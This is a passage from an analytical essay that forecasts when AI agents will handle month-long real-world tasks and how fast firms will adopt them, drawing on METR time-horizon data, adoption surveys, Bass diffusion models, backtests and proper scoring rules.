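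METR's own measurements provide a check that doesn't use the ECI. In November, frontier models including GPT-6 Astra had a 50% horizon of about 40 hours, roughly 19 times OpenAI's internal 50% horizon of 2.1 hours from the curve above. This ratio is rough because OpenAI's researchers may have used several models, but it suggests that the gap is real and somewhat smaller at 50% success.

#### Anthropic's lead

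Another objection is that Anthropic may be far ahead, in which case data from OpenAI and Google would understate what the best models can do at work. Naam replies that Anthropic hasn't published data as detailed as OpenAI's. He calls it irresponsible that the company made METR redact the most compelling evidence in its November assessment.

Missing data can't show that Anthropic lacks a lead, but the objection mostly affects the ratios of 133 and 177, which compare OpenAI and Google with the best model from any company. The ratios of 33 and 41 already compare matched models. A real-work horizon 33 times OpenAI's would put Anthropic's agents five doublings ahead, or a year and a half at the current pace. That is unlikely, because the two companies' best public models have nearly equal ECI scores.

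#### Impossible tasks

The objection about impossible tasks is the most serious, because an 80% horizon is very sensitive to them. Some delegated tasks may be impossible, for example because a file is missing or the idea behind an experiment is wrong. If 10% are impossible, an agent has to succeed at 89% of the rest to reach 80% overall. The table shows how much this shortens the measured horizon, assuming a slope of 0.6.

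| Share of impossible tasks | 80% horizon too short by a factor of | 50% horizon too short by a factor of |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.6 | 1.2 |
| 10% | 3.2 | 1.5 |
| 15% | 10 | 1.8 |
| 20% | There is no 80% horizon | 2.3 |

If 15% of the tasks in OpenAI's data were impossible, Naam's factor of 33 would shrink to about 3. Nobody outside the company knows the actual share, and leaving out uncertain outcomes may already have removed some of them. The gap at 50% success is therefore better for forecasting, because even a 20% share of impossible tasks changes it by little more than a factor of two.

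A constant share of impossible tasks shortens the horizon by the same factor each month, so impossible tasks would explain a widening gap only if their share were growing. Naam finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly than the benchmark trend from June to October, yet success on two-to-four-hour tasks doubled between March and the November report. These could both be true if agents are getting better at long tasks while still failing short ones for reasons unrelated to length, such as missing information. But Naam's comparison covers only four months, about one doubling on METR's trend, and the tasks changed during that time.

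#### Whose hours?

The gap may also come partly from measuring task time for different people. METR's benchmark hours are the time taken by contractors new to the project, while OpenAI's estimates may describe a researcher who knows the code. If they do, a 12-minute task could take a contractor between one and 3.6 hours, based on the finding by Kwa and colleagues that contractors take 5 to 18 times as long. Naam's ratio of 33 implies a matched benchmark horizon of about 6.6 hours, so the remaining gap would be a factor of about two to seven instead of 33.

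The correction is still necessary, because a firm that wants to know when AI can do a month of its employees' work has to measure that month in its employees' hours. But an observed gap already includes the effects of context, messiness and strict scoring, so a forecaster who multiplied it by a separate factor for each would count them twice.

### Turning the gap into a delay

If real-work horizons are a constant factor shorter than benchmark horizons, both double at the same pace and the delay is

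*delay = doubling time × log₂(gap)*

A 33-fold gap is about five doublings. Real work therefore reaches any given horizon about 18 months after the benchmark does if each doubling takes 3.6 months, and about 35 months after if each takes seven.

| Gap | Doublings | Delay at 3.6 months | Delay at 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 (rough estimate at 50% success) | 4.2 | 15 months | 30 months |
| 33 (OpenAI, matched models) | 5.0 | 18 months | 35 months |
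| 41 (Google, matched models) | 5.4 | 19 months | 38 months |
| 133 (OpenAI, against the frontier) | 7.1 | 25 months | 49 months |

The last row combines two gaps, one between tests and real work and one between OpenAI's models and the frontier, so it is the wrong correction for a forecast about work done with the best model.

The lag can be checked against an older measurement without choosing a doubling time. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, had an 80% horizon of 15 minutes on METR's tasks. OpenAI's internal horizon was about 12 minutes around September 2026. By this measure, real work was at least 19 months behind the benchmark, close to the 18 months in the table.

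The month-long software task is defined by a 50% horizon, so the gap should be measured at 50% too. A gap of 19 moves the date from June 2027 to September 2028, and a gap of 33 moves it to December 2028. Correcting for either gap delays the date by at least 15 months, while the choice between them changes it by only three.

The true delay could be somewhat shorter if moving from 2-minute to 30-minute tasks is as easy at work as Nguyen and Fithian found it to be on METR's tasks. The 1.3 doublings from 12 to 30 minutes would then take little time, and the remaining 3.7 doublings to 6.6 hours would take about 13 months at the current pace. But the move may be harder at work, since a 30-minute task there can depend on much more background knowledge than a 2-minute one.

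### If real work improves more slowly

A fixed delay is right only if the gap stays the same, which forecasters dispute. In the comments on Ho's essay, Thomas Kwa predicted that more realistic tasks would be harder by a constant factor but improve at similar rates. Another commenter expected slower progress on tests whose scores are closer to economic output. The original METR data support Kwa's prediction, since performance improved at similar rates on the messier and the cleaner tasks. But the data didn't include the messiest real work, and Kwa also noted that growth rates vary significantly between domains.

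If real work does improve more slowly, the forecaster needs a second trend with its own starting value and doubling time. The delay then has two parts:

*delay = T_w × log₂(gap) + (T_w − T_b) × log₂(level / current benchmark horizon)*

*T_w* is the doubling time for real work and *T_b* is the doubling time for the benchmark. The first term accounts for today's gap. The second accounts for the extra gap that opens while the benchmark rises to the level, so it grows as the level gets further away. If the doubling times are equal, the second term is zero and the formula is the same as before.

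The next table starts in November 2026 with a benchmark horizon of 40 hours and a real-work horizon of 2.1 hours. The benchmark horizon doubles every 3.6 months and crosses the two levels in June 2027 and July 2028.

| Doubling time for real work | 167 hours of real work | Delay | 2,000 hours of real work | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.6 months | September 2028 | 15 months | October 2029 | 15 months |
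| 5 months | June 2029 | 24 months | December 2030 | 29 months |
| 7 months | July 2030 | 37 months | August 2032 | 49 months |
| 12 months | February 2033 | 68 months | September 2036 | 98 months |

The doubling time for real work is now the most important and least certain number in the forecast. OpenAI's two success rates gave a doubling time of 2.8 or 4.6 months, depending on the slope, and Naam's comparison suggests a considerably slower one. All of these estimates come from less than a year of data on a changing set of tasks.

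A company could get a better estimate cheaply by setting aside a fixed sample of tasks its staff have finished, recording how long each took, and giving every new frontier model the same tasks with the same information. The staff who did the work would then grade the results without knowing which were AI-made. After about a year, the company could fit a second trend to its own work. Until then, it makes sense to use the constant-gap date as the early case and publish at least one slower trend beside it.

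## Adding the delay between capability and widespread use

If the gap between performance on tests and on real work stays constant, AI agents will complete month-long tasks from a firm's own work with a 50% success rate by about September 2028. A forecast of when a tenth of firms will use agents this way has to add a deployment delay to that date. There is enough evidence to estimate the delay from its parts instead of picking a round number such as four years.

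### What holds a new capability back

A developer may have a new model for weeks before releasing it, at least 47 days in the case of Claude Mythos 5.2. If the capability trend uses release dates, the crossing date already includes this wait.

After release, an AI system may still be too expensive for many firms to use. Epoch AI's *LLM inference prices have fallen rapidly but unequally across tasks* (2025) found that the price of reaching a fixed score fell by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the benchmark and the score, with a median of 50. If an agent costs ten times what a firm would pay, the firm waits log 10 / log 9 years, or about 13 months, at the slowest rate and about seven months at the median. The real wait could be longer because these are prices per unit of text, and an agent on a long task produces far more text than a chatbot answering a question.

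Some firms can't send their data to an outside company, so they wait for an open-weight model they can run on their own computers. Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) that on 3 December the best open-weight model was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (2026), Epoch AI put the gap for cybersecurity at six to seven months. A bank that wants to search its own code for security flaws would therefore wait about twice as long as the overall figure implies.

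In regulated work, approval can take longer than all of this. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, write that medical AI systems that match doctors' diagnostic accuracy in research often take another three to five years to reach widespread use. Regulators have to approve them, hospitals have to fit them into clinical work, and physicians need training. But healthcare isn't slow to adopt every kind of AI. Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks* charts US Census Bureau data in which 27.6% of healthcare and social assistance businesses used AI by early October 2026, against 24.6% of all businesses. The survey covers AI use in any business function, so a clinic that drafts letters with a chatbot counts as a user.

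Regulators can also let use begin before they have finished judging a system. On 5 October 2026, Utah began a pilot in which an AI system from Nolla Health issues new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit. According to *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Becker's Hospital Review, 2026), a physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions afterwards for the next 400, and then checks a weekly sample. If the system treated 20 patients a week (an invented rate), it would reach the last stage in under six months. But it can choose only from a short list of topical treatments, so the pilot is weak evidence of how long riskier drugs would take.

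The remaining part, integration, is the hardest to estimate. A firm has to connect the agent to its data, decide who checks the results and change how people work. Bengio and colleagues report that coding assistants became widespread among software developers within one to four years of release. *Agentic Much?* (2026), a study of projects on the code-hosting site GitHub, found that developers adopted coding agents quickly and broadly, though only a small share of projects relied on them for most changes.

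Software probably has close to the shortest delay. The Minneapolis Fed's *AI adoption in business grows steadily but unevenly* reports lower adoption in legal and compliance work, which requires expert judgment and carries professional liability. Small and medium-sized firms, which employ 60% of the world's workers, often lack the expertise, computing infrastructure or money to integrate AI.

Adding up these waits would overstate the delay, because several run at the same time. Suppose release takes two months, the price takes another eight months to fall, and integration takes 24. These add up to 34 months, but a firm that starts preparing its data and staff at release will be ready after 26, because the price falls while it prepares.

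### How many firms and workers use AI now

A quarter of US businesses used AI in late 2026, according to Census figures from a Goldman Sachs report cited in *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Estimates from other surveys range from 6% to 78%, mostly because the surveys count different things. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) attributes much of the spread to firm size. About 57% of US firms have fewer than five employees. Firms with at least 250 employees make up only 0.9% of firms but employ 56% of workers, and they use AI the most.

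Weighting firms by employment raises the measured rate of AI use a lot. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, a Census Bureau working paper, found that 18% of firms used AI around the end of 2025, but 32% when each firm counted in proportion to its staff. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, breaks the Census data down by firm size. Surveys of workers can also measure how much people use AI. Nordqvist (2026), in *Nearly half of employed US adults say they use Generative AI*, reports a survey that estimates hours of use, and Gallup's *Artificial Intelligence* page tracks frequency of use.

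| What the survey counts | Share | Date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers at firms that have adopted AI | 78% | November 2025 | Allen |
| Employees who use AI at least a few times a year | 53% | August 2026 | Gallup |
| Workers who use generative AI for their jobs | 45.2% | May 2026 | Nordqvist |
| Businesses with 250 or more employees that use AI | 40.7% | October 2026 | Willison |
| All businesses that use AI | 25.0% | Late 2026 | Lichtenberg |
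| Employees who use AI daily | 16% | August 2026 | Gallup |
| Working hours in which people use generative AI | 6.3% | May 2026 | Nordqvist |

A forecast that "half of the workforce will use AI" has already come true by one measure and could be many years off by another. The measures also grow at different speeds. Kemp, in *Rising AI Adoption Spurs Workforce Changes*, reported that in early 2026, 41% of employees worked for an organisation that had adopted AI and 13% used AI daily. By the second quarter, according to Semafor's *More US employees are using AI, poll finds* (2026), organisational adoption had risen six percentage points and daily use only two.

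A change in survey wording can look like a sudden rise in adoption. In *AI and Employment*, Tabarrok (2026) reports that the Census figure rose from 3.7% in September 2023 to about 10% in late 2025. It then jumped to about 18% because the Bureau stopped asking about AI "in producing goods or services" and began asking about any business function. Since 19 October 2026, following an executive order, the survey has asked about "Super Intelligence or SI (formerly referred to as Artificial Intelligence or AI)". Willison wonders whether this will affect the answers. Forecasters should treat the results from each wording as a separate series.

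The Census Bureau also asks firms whether they expect to be using AI in six months, which provides a short-range forecast to compare with any model. TechInformed reports that in late 2023 firms were too optimistic, expecting the share using AI to grow by more than a quarter in six months when it grew by 14%. Recent forecasts have been too low, and actual use is now 2.3 percentage points above what firms predicted six months earlier. The latest forecast is that 28.2% of firms will be using AI in six months.

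### Reading a delay from the Bass model

In 1969 the marketing researcher Frank Bass published a model of how a new product spreads, which forecasters still use to turn early adoption data into dates:

*dF/dt = (p + qF)(1 − F)*

- *F* is the share of eventual users who have adopted the product by time *t*.
- *p* is the rate at which people adopt it on their own, whatever others do.
- *q* measures imitation, so *qF* grows as more people adopt.
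- *1 − F* is the share who haven't adopted yet.

Early on, almost all adoption comes from *p*. As users accumulate, imitation takes over, and growth slows again when few potential users remain. The result is an S-shaped curve. To find when it reaches a given share:

1. Move everything containing *F* to one side, which gives dF / ((p + qF)(1 − F)) = dt.
2. Integrate from zero users at time zero. This gives ln((1 + (q/p)F) / (1 − F)) = (p + q)t.
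3. Divide by p + q to get the time:

*t = ln((1 + (q/p)F) / (1 − F)) / (p + q)*

In 1990, Fareena Sultan, John Farley and Donald Lehmann reviewed past applications of such models and found averages of 0.03 for *p* and 0.38 for *q*, with time in years. With these values, a product reaches a tenth of its eventual users after 2.3 years.

The same equation gives rough values of *p* and *q* for AI use in US firms. The Census share was 17.3% in early November 2025 and 24.6% in early October 2026, with the same question wording both times. If adoption started from zero when OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and every firm eventually adopts AI, *p* is about 0.04 and *q* is about 0.31. The table shows how many years adoption takes to reach a given share under each set of values.

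| Share of eventual users | 10% | 25% | 50% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of past products | 2.3 | 4.2 | 6.6 | 11.8 |
| AI in US firms | 1.9 | 3.9 | 6.5 | 12.5 |

By this measure, AI is spreading through firms about as fast as an ordinary successful product. The curve reaches half of all firms in mid-2029. It puts the share of firms at about 29.5% six months after the 25% mark. That is close to the firms' own forecast of 28.2%, and slightly closer to the 30.5% that results from adding their latest error of 2.3 points.

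A curve with two adjustable numbers can fit any two data points, so the fit is no evidence for the model. The starting point is also wrong, because some firms used older kinds of AI before ChatGPT. And we can't tell from the data how many firms will eventually adopt AI. If adoption levels off at 60% of firms instead of 100%, the refitted curve reaches half of all firms a year later, in mid-2030. It still takes about two years to reach a tenth of firms, so the forecast is much more reliable for a low share than for a high one.

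A new capability could spread faster or more slowly than AI as a whole did. A quarter of firms already use AI, and many of them will get the better model through a subscription they already have, which would speed adoption. But the Census counts a firm as a user if it used AI even once in the past two weeks, and handing a month of work to an agent is a much bigger step. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero et al., 2026), a survey of nearly 6,000 executives in four countries, found that 69% of firms actively used AI, but the executives themselves used it for an average of only 1.5 hours a week. Coding assistants took one to four years to spread, and that range is reasonable for month-long software tasks. Within it, two years is a slightly optimistic estimate.

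### Adding two uncertain dates

Suppose the capability date has a standard deviation of six months, and the forecaster is 90% confident that the delay will be between one and four years. If the delay roughly follows a normal distribution and doesn't depend on the capability date, the two uncertainties combine like this:

1. The middle 90% of a normal distribution is 3.29 standard deviations wide. The delay's range is 36 months wide, so its standard deviation is 36 / 3.29 = 10.9 months. Its mean is 30 months.
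2. The variances of independent quantities add, so the total variance is 6² + 10.9², or about 156.
3. The standard deviation of the date of use is the square root of 156, or 12.5 months.
4. The delay supplies 120 of the 156, about three quarters of the variance.

If AI reaches the capability in September 2028, the central estimate for widespread use is March 2031, with a 90% range from mid-2029 to late 2032.

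Better capability measurements would narrow this range only slightly. Halving the uncertainty in the capability date would reduce the total standard deviation from 12.5 months to 11.3, while halving the uncertainty in the delay would reduce it to 8.1. Forecasters with limited time would therefore gain more from studying adoption data, although most published arguments about AI forecasts concern the capability curve.

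That advice depends on the six-month standard deviation for the capability date, which is rather narrow. The random walk fitted to METR's horizons gave an 80% range 32 months wide, which corresponds to a standard deviation of about 12.5 months. With that figure, the total standard deviation rises to 16.6 months and the delay accounts for only 43% of the variance.

The normal distribution is also used for convenience. Deployment delays can't be negative, but they can be very long. A lognormal distribution with the same 90% range of one to four years has both properties. Its median is two years instead of two and a half, so the median date of widespread use moves about six months earlier.

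### When capable AI speeds up its own adoption

The sum above treats the two dates as independent, but an agent that can do a month of software work can probably also help install itself, for example by connecting a firm's databases or writing tests for its own output.

To see the effect, suppose deployment would take *D* years at today's speed, but that its speed grows continuously at a rate *g* once the capability exists. After *T* years, firms have done as much deployment work as they would have done in (e^(gT) − 1)/g years at today's speed. Setting this equal to *D* and solving for *T* gives

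*T = ln(1 + gD) / g*

The growth rates here are invented.

| Delay at today's speed | 1 year | 2.5 years | 4 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed grows 25% a year | 0.9 | 2.0 | 2.9 |
| Speed grows 50% a year | 0.8 | 1.7 | 2.4 |

Acceleration shortens the longest delays the most, because the speed-up has more time to build. It therefore moves the expected date earlier and narrows the range of delays. It doesn't shorten steps with a fixed length. If a fixed-length approval process takes up one of the 2.5 years, 25% growth shortens the total only to 2.3 years.

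This also makes the delay depend on the capability date. If AI progresses quickly, it crosses the level early and then keeps improving quickly, which shortens the delay. Suppose the crossing comes six months early in a fast world, in March 2028, and the speed of deployment grows 50% a year. Firms then reach the stated use in December 2029. In a slow world, the crossing comes six months late, in March 2029, and deployment never speeds up, so firms reach that use in September 2031. The dates of use are 21 months apart, although the crossing dates are only a year apart.

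This dependence adds a term to the variance formula equal to twice the correlation times the product of the two standard deviations. A correlation of 0.5 raises the total standard deviation from 12.5 months to 14.9. The correlation could also be negative, because a late crossing gives firms and regulators more years to prepare. At −0.5, the total standard deviation falls to 9.5 months. Nobody has measured this correlation, but a forecaster who believes that AI will speed up its own adoption should use a positive one.

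### Slow or fast diffusion

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's economic effects to take decades. They distinguish three stages: inventing a method, building useful products with it, and changing how people and organisations work. They think the third is slower than the others because organisations can change only so fast and, where mistakes are dangerous, need experience from real use before they can safely use AI more widely.

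Electrification is their main precedent. Factory owners at first replaced the steam engine with an electric motor and gained little. The large gains came decades later, after they had redesigned their buildings and production lines around many small motors. A firm that gives its staff a chatbot and changes nothing else may be at the same early stage.

Longer historical records also suggest that technologies spread slowly. *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2010) covers the spread of 15 technologies through 166 countries over two centuries. On average, a country adopted a technology 45 years after its invention. But this lag ends when a technology reaches a country, so it excludes the time firms there took to use it widely. The lag was also much shorter for newer technologies.

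For AI, that kind of lag has almost disappeared, because anyone with an internet connection can try a new model on the day of its release. But use still varies widely between countries. Bengio and colleagues report that more than half the population uses AI in some countries, while the share is probably below 10% across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America.

Some people expect AI to spread quickly because, unlike electric motors, which couldn't redesign factories, it could help change the organisations that use it. As Sarma and colleagues summarise this view, highly capable AI could adapt to each organisation, learn on the job and remove obstacles to its own deployment, while competition would push firms and governments to adopt it. They add that current adoption data can't settle the question, because current systems don't yet have these abilities.

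Narayanan and Kapoor cited an estimate that generative AI assisted between 0.5% and 3.5% of US working hours in 2024, which they took as a sign of shallow use. The May 2026 figure of 6.3% is nearly twice the top of that range, so use is deepening as well as spreading, though it still covers only a small part of the working week.

People can also adopt AI tools before the benefits are proven. In a 2025 trial by METR, which Sarma and colleagues describe, experienced open-source developers took 19% longer with AI tools but believed the tools had made them 20% faster. The tools have improved a lot since, but the result shows that people will adopt a tool because it seems to help. Consistent with this, Yotzov and colleagues found that nine in ten executives reported no effect of AI on their firms' employment or productivity over the previous three years.

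The argument for fast adoption is stronger when predicting when a tenth of firms will use agents for month-long software tasks. The work is digital, rarely needs a regulator's approval, and resembles work in which coding assistants have already spread quickly. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is much stronger for hospitals, courts and any forecast about productivity. A forecaster could accept both positions by using a delay of one to four years for software and adding three to five years for medical diagnosis.

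### The 69 years between two survey answers

In the 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median date for full automation of labour (2116) was 69 years after the median date for machines that outperform people at every task (2047). This gap would be the expected delay if the earlier date were about capability and the later one about deployment.

But in the survey described in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025) told people answering either question to "think feasibility, not adoption". The main difference between the questions was that one was about tasks and the other about occupations. An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that outperform people at every task should also be able to do every occupation, and the two predicted dates should be close together. Different groups of researchers answered the two questions, so few had reason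 to notice that the answers conflicted.

Framing therefore explains at least part of the gap, and probably most of it. Some respondents may have thought about adoption despite the instruction, since "full automation of labour" sounds like something that happens in workplaces. But the gap changes too much between surveys to be a considered view of deployment. In the 2022 survey the medians were 2060 and 2164, a gap of 104 years, and it shrank by 35 years in a single year.

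A survey could measure the delay properly by fixing the capability date in the question. For instance, it could ask researchers and managers to suppose that, from September 2028, an AI agent on sale to the public can complete month-long software tasks with a 50% success rate. It could then ask when a tenth of firms will be using such an agent for those tasks.

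## Checking forecasts against what happened

Nobody can score a forecast for 2028 until 2028, but a forecaster can find out now how the same method would have done in the past. A backtest of a fitted trend goes like this:

1. Pick a past date and keep only the measurements that were public by then.
2. Fit the trend by rules fixed in advance for choosing the models, the first year and the curve.
3. Forecast the measure at several distances, such as six and twelve months, with a probability for each range of values.
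4. Score each forecast against the value that researchers later measured.
5. Move the date forward and repeat.

It is hard to limit a backtest to data that was public at the time of the forecast. Someone backtesting a forecast from late 2025 would probably download METR's current figures. But METR (2026) changed its tasks in January 2026, and the trend fitted to the revised figures is steeper than any that a forecaster could have fitted in 2025, so using them would make the method look better than it was. METR also takes at least one to two weeks to measure a model and skips some releases, so anyone making a forecast for December has to state whether a result published in January counts.

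The half-year series used earlier for the random walk is long enough for a small backtest. At each cut-off, the forecast change for every later half-year is the average of all the changes up to that point. All figures are in doublings.

| Cut-off | Forecast for the next half-year | What happened | Miss after six months | Miss after a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | 0.02 | 2.40 | 2.38 | 4.02 |
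| September 2024 | 0.81 | 1.66 | 0.85 | 1.87 |
| March 2025 | 1.02 | 1.83 | 0.81 | 1.53 |
| September 2025 | 1.19 | 1.75 | 0.56 | |

Every forecast was too low. For the three cut-offs with a one-year result, the average miss grew from 1.3 doublings at six months to 2.5 at a year. Independent shocks would partly cancel, and the misses would grow more slowly than that. These nearly doubled because the method kept averaging in the flat year before reasoning models arrived. (The series mixes two releases of METR's estimates, so it breaks the rule about public data and is only an illustration.)

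### Scoring the whole forecast

The table scores only central estimates. If a forecaster also gives probabilities, the score should reward them for reporting the probabilities they actually believe. Counting how often the outcome falls inside the stated range doesn't do this, because anyone can get a perfect score by giving a range from one minute to a century.

A proper scoring rule is one under which forecasters expect their best score when they report what they really believe. The simplest is the log score, the natural logarithm of the probability given to what happened. Suppose a forecaster believes an event has probability *q* but reports *p*. The expected score is

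*q ln p + (1 − q) ln(1 − p)*

If a forecaster believes an event has probability *q* but reports *p*, their expected logarithmic score is *q* ln *p* + (1 − *q*) ln(1 − *p*). The slope of this score in *p* is *q*/*p* − (1 − *q*)/(1 − *p*), which is zero only when *p* equals *q*, so reporting a higher or lower probability than they believe lowers their expected score.

For example, two people forecast next year's time horizon:

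| | Under 4 hours | 4 to 8 hours | Over 8 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious forecast | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| Confident forecast | 90% | 9% | 1% |

If the horizon is under 4 hours, the confident forecaster scores ln 0.9 = −0.11 and the other forecaster scores ln 0.5 = −0.69, so the confident forecaster wins by 0.58. If it is over 8 hours, the confident forecaster scores −4.61 and the other scores −1.61, so the confident forecaster loses by 3.0. If these were the only two possible outcomes, the confident forecaster would have to be right about five times in six to have the higher average score.

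Nguyen and Fithian used proper scoring rules to compare ways of estimating time horizons. Their scores measure how well a method predicts whether a model passes a task, not how well the method predicts the performance of next year's models.

### Ten models are not ten tests

A backtest with ten new models gives fewer than ten independent checks on a forecast, because the models are tested on the same tasks. Kwa and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.73 between models' success rates across tasks. After they allowed for task length, the correlation was still 0.40, so tasks that are unusually easy for their length for one model tend to be unusually easy for the others.

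When *n* measurements have errors with a correlation of *ρ*, their average is only as precise as the average of

*n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)*

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.40, ten models count as 10/4.6, or about two. Adding models hardly helps, because the number can never exceed 1/*ρ*, which is 2.5.

Errors shared across models distort the trend's slope less than they distort any one model's horizon, which is why Kwa and colleagues trust the trend more. But the models also share advances in training, so every forecast made shortly before reasoning models arrived was too low for the same reason. The four misses in the table above are therefore closer to one independent error than to four.

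Overlapping forecasts cause the same problem. Forecasts made in March and April for the same December are almost the same forecast, so the second adds little to the record.

### METR's 2025 trend, one year on

Kwa and colleagues tested their trend against older models before they published it. Their first dataset covered only 2023 and 2024 and had two models from 2023. It gave a doubling time of about six months with very wide error bars, or about three months for the 2024 models alone, so they judged that any extrapolation from it would be fragile. They then wrote tasks short enough to measure GPT-2 and GPT-3, and the trend from the newer models matched the older ones fairly well. This was a real test on unseen data, but it could not show whether growth would remain as steady as it had been up to then.

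The forward test starts from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's time horizon of 50 minutes in February 2025. If the horizon doubles every seven months, the forecast for February 2026 is 50 × 2^(12/7) minutes, or 2.7 hours. Claude Opus 4.6's horizon was 12 hours, 2.1 doublings above that forecast. The table also includes forecasts for doubling times of four months and 104 days, the latter being what Kwa and colleagues found for models from 2024. The November measurement was reported as a work week, which is taken here as 40 hours.

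| Doubling time | February 2026 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 2.7 hours | 6.7 hours |
| 4 months | 6.7 hours | 32 hours |
| 104 days | 9.5 hours | 59 hours |
| Measured | 12 hours (5.3 to 66) | about 40 hours |

Claude Opus 4.6's interval spans 3.6 doublings, more than the forecast error. It includes the four-month forecast of 6.7 hours but not the seven-month forecast of 2.7 hours. ErnestScribbler found that allowing for uncertainty in the human timings widens the intervals by 14%. Widening this interval by that much on a logarithmic scale would lower its bottom end to about 4.7 hours, still well above 2.7 hours.

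The starting value is also uncertain. On METR's newer tasks, the estimate for Claude 3.7 Sonnet ranges from 32 to 106 minutes. Doubling every seven months from 106 minutes gives 5.8 hours, just inside the interval for Claude Opus 4.6. Measurement error alone could therefore explain the miss, but only if METR had badly underestimated the older model and badly overestimated the newer one. Both models were measured on mostly the same tasks, so errors in opposite directions are less likely than errors in the same direction. The gap has also widened, to 2.6 doublings in November, so the seven-month trend was almost certainly too slow.

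The 2025 paper already contained the better forecast. Kwa and colleagues reported that if the pace of 2024 and 2025 continued, about half the probability for a one-month horizon would fall in 2027 and early 2028. They trusted this forecast less because it rested on six models, and that caution was reasonable at the time. The four-month line in the table shouldn't count as a forecasting success, because nobody picked it out in advance.

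### Cotra's forecast for the end of 2026

On 14 January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, forecast what the longest 50% time horizon would be at the end of the year. Claude Opus 4.5 then held the record, at about five hours. Cotra reasoned that horizons had been doubling a little less than twice a year, and that at this rate the record would reach somewhat under 20 hours. She raised her median to 24 hours because growth might have sped up. Her 20th percentile was about 15 hours and her 80th about 40.

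By 5 March she thought this forecast was much too low. Claude Opus 4.6 had come out only two and a half months after Claude Opus 4.5, and its results on METR's longest software tasks persuaded her. Of the 19 tasks estimated to take more than eight hours, it solved 14 at least some of the time and four reliably. She didn't take the 12-hour estimate for the model literally. With ten months to go, she found it implausible that agents would still fail half of all 24-hour tasks in December. Her new guess was over 100 hours, if METR could measure it.

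By the November update from Kinniment and colleagues, the frontier was at about 40 hours, 0.7 doublings above Cotra's January median and 1.3 doublings below her March guess of 100 hours. At METR's 3.6-month doubling time, it would end the year at around 52 hours, roughly one doubling above the January forecast and one below the March guess. So the January forecast was too low, as she suspected, but her March correction seems too high by about as much. This comparison is rough, and the March guess could still turn out right if a strong model is released in December.

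Her percentiles put 30% on 24 to 40 hours and 20% on anything longer, so the log score is −1.20 if the year ends just under 40 hours and −1.61 if it ends just over. A trivial difference in the horizon shouldn't matter that much. The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) avoids the problem by using the whole curve:

*CRPS = ∫ (F(x) − H(x))² dx*

*F(x)* is the forecast probability that the value is *x* or less, and *H(x)* is 0 when *x* is below the actual value and 1 otherwise. A lower score is better, and a single-number forecast scores its distance from the actual value. If Cotra's forecast follows a normal curve in doublings, its standard deviation is 0.84, and it scores 0.44 against an actual value of 40 hours. The long-run trend alone gives just under 20 hours, which is slightly more than one doubling too low, so it scores slightly more than 1. Raising the median and stating a wide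 range both improved on that extrapolation.

### Forecasts of benchmark scores

Percentage scores on benchmarks have a longer record. Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, ran a backtest on 38 models and six benchmarks. They sorted the models by release date into four groups of similar size, then predicted each later group by fitting each method to all the groups before it.

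They compared six methods. Two predict the score directly, one from training compute and the other from release date. The other four first predict a general measure of ability, either Elo or PC-1, and then convert it into a score. Elo is a rating based on which of two answers users prefer. PC-1 is the single number that best summarises a model's results on many benchmarks. The table gives the root mean square error for frontier models in percentage points, a measure of typical error that gives large misses extra weight.

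| Route to the score | Starting from compute | Starting from release date |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| Through Elo | 19.7 | 9.5 |
| Through PC-1 | 10.5 | 8.2 |

Release date was a better predictor than compute in both two-step methods, which is some support for forecasting from release dates. But Pimpale and colleagues scored forecasts only for frontier models, of which there were few, and some test windows lasted just two months. They acknowledge that this is little evidence about longer forecasts.

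Pimpale and colleagues also made dated forecasts, using Elo because most public models have a rating. They predicted that in January 2026 the top score on the software benchmark SWE-bench Verified would be 87% with the best available agent software and 54% with a simple agent. The best published result by then was about 81%, from Claude Opus 4.5, which was six points below the higher forecast and within the error of the backtest. The same model scored about 74% with a minimal agent on the benchmark's own leaderboard, 20 points above the lower forecast, but that agent differs from the one Pimpale and colleagues built. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 33% with their agent and 62% with the best public one, so the choice of agent alone can change the accuracy of a forecast by almost 30 points if the forecast doesn't specify which agent to use.

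AI 2027 overestimated progress by more. A reader noted in *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) that its path for SWE-bench required 85% by the end of August 2025. The best score was 75%, up from about 64% when the scenario came out in April, so models had made about half the predicted gain. Just after GPT-5 scored an 80% horizon of 25 minutes, another reader read four hours for the end of 2025 off the scenario's superexponential curve. The early version of Claude Mythos Preview was still at about three hours in May 2026. ryan_greenblatt had also seen reasonable arguments for a 50% horizon of eight hours by August 2025, when the record was 2 hours 17 minutes.

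People who forecast by judgement did worse in the opposite direction. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked domain experts and superforecasters (people with an excellent record on other questions) about AI results up to 2025. In 2025 it reported the probabilities they had given to what then happened:

| Result by mid-2025 | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
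| Best score on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Best score on QuALITY (questions on long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The average log scores are −2.6 and −1.6. Knowing the field helped, but both groups underestimated progress on all four questions. One wave of better models produced all four results, so these underestimates are also weaker evidence of a lasting bias than four independent errors would be.

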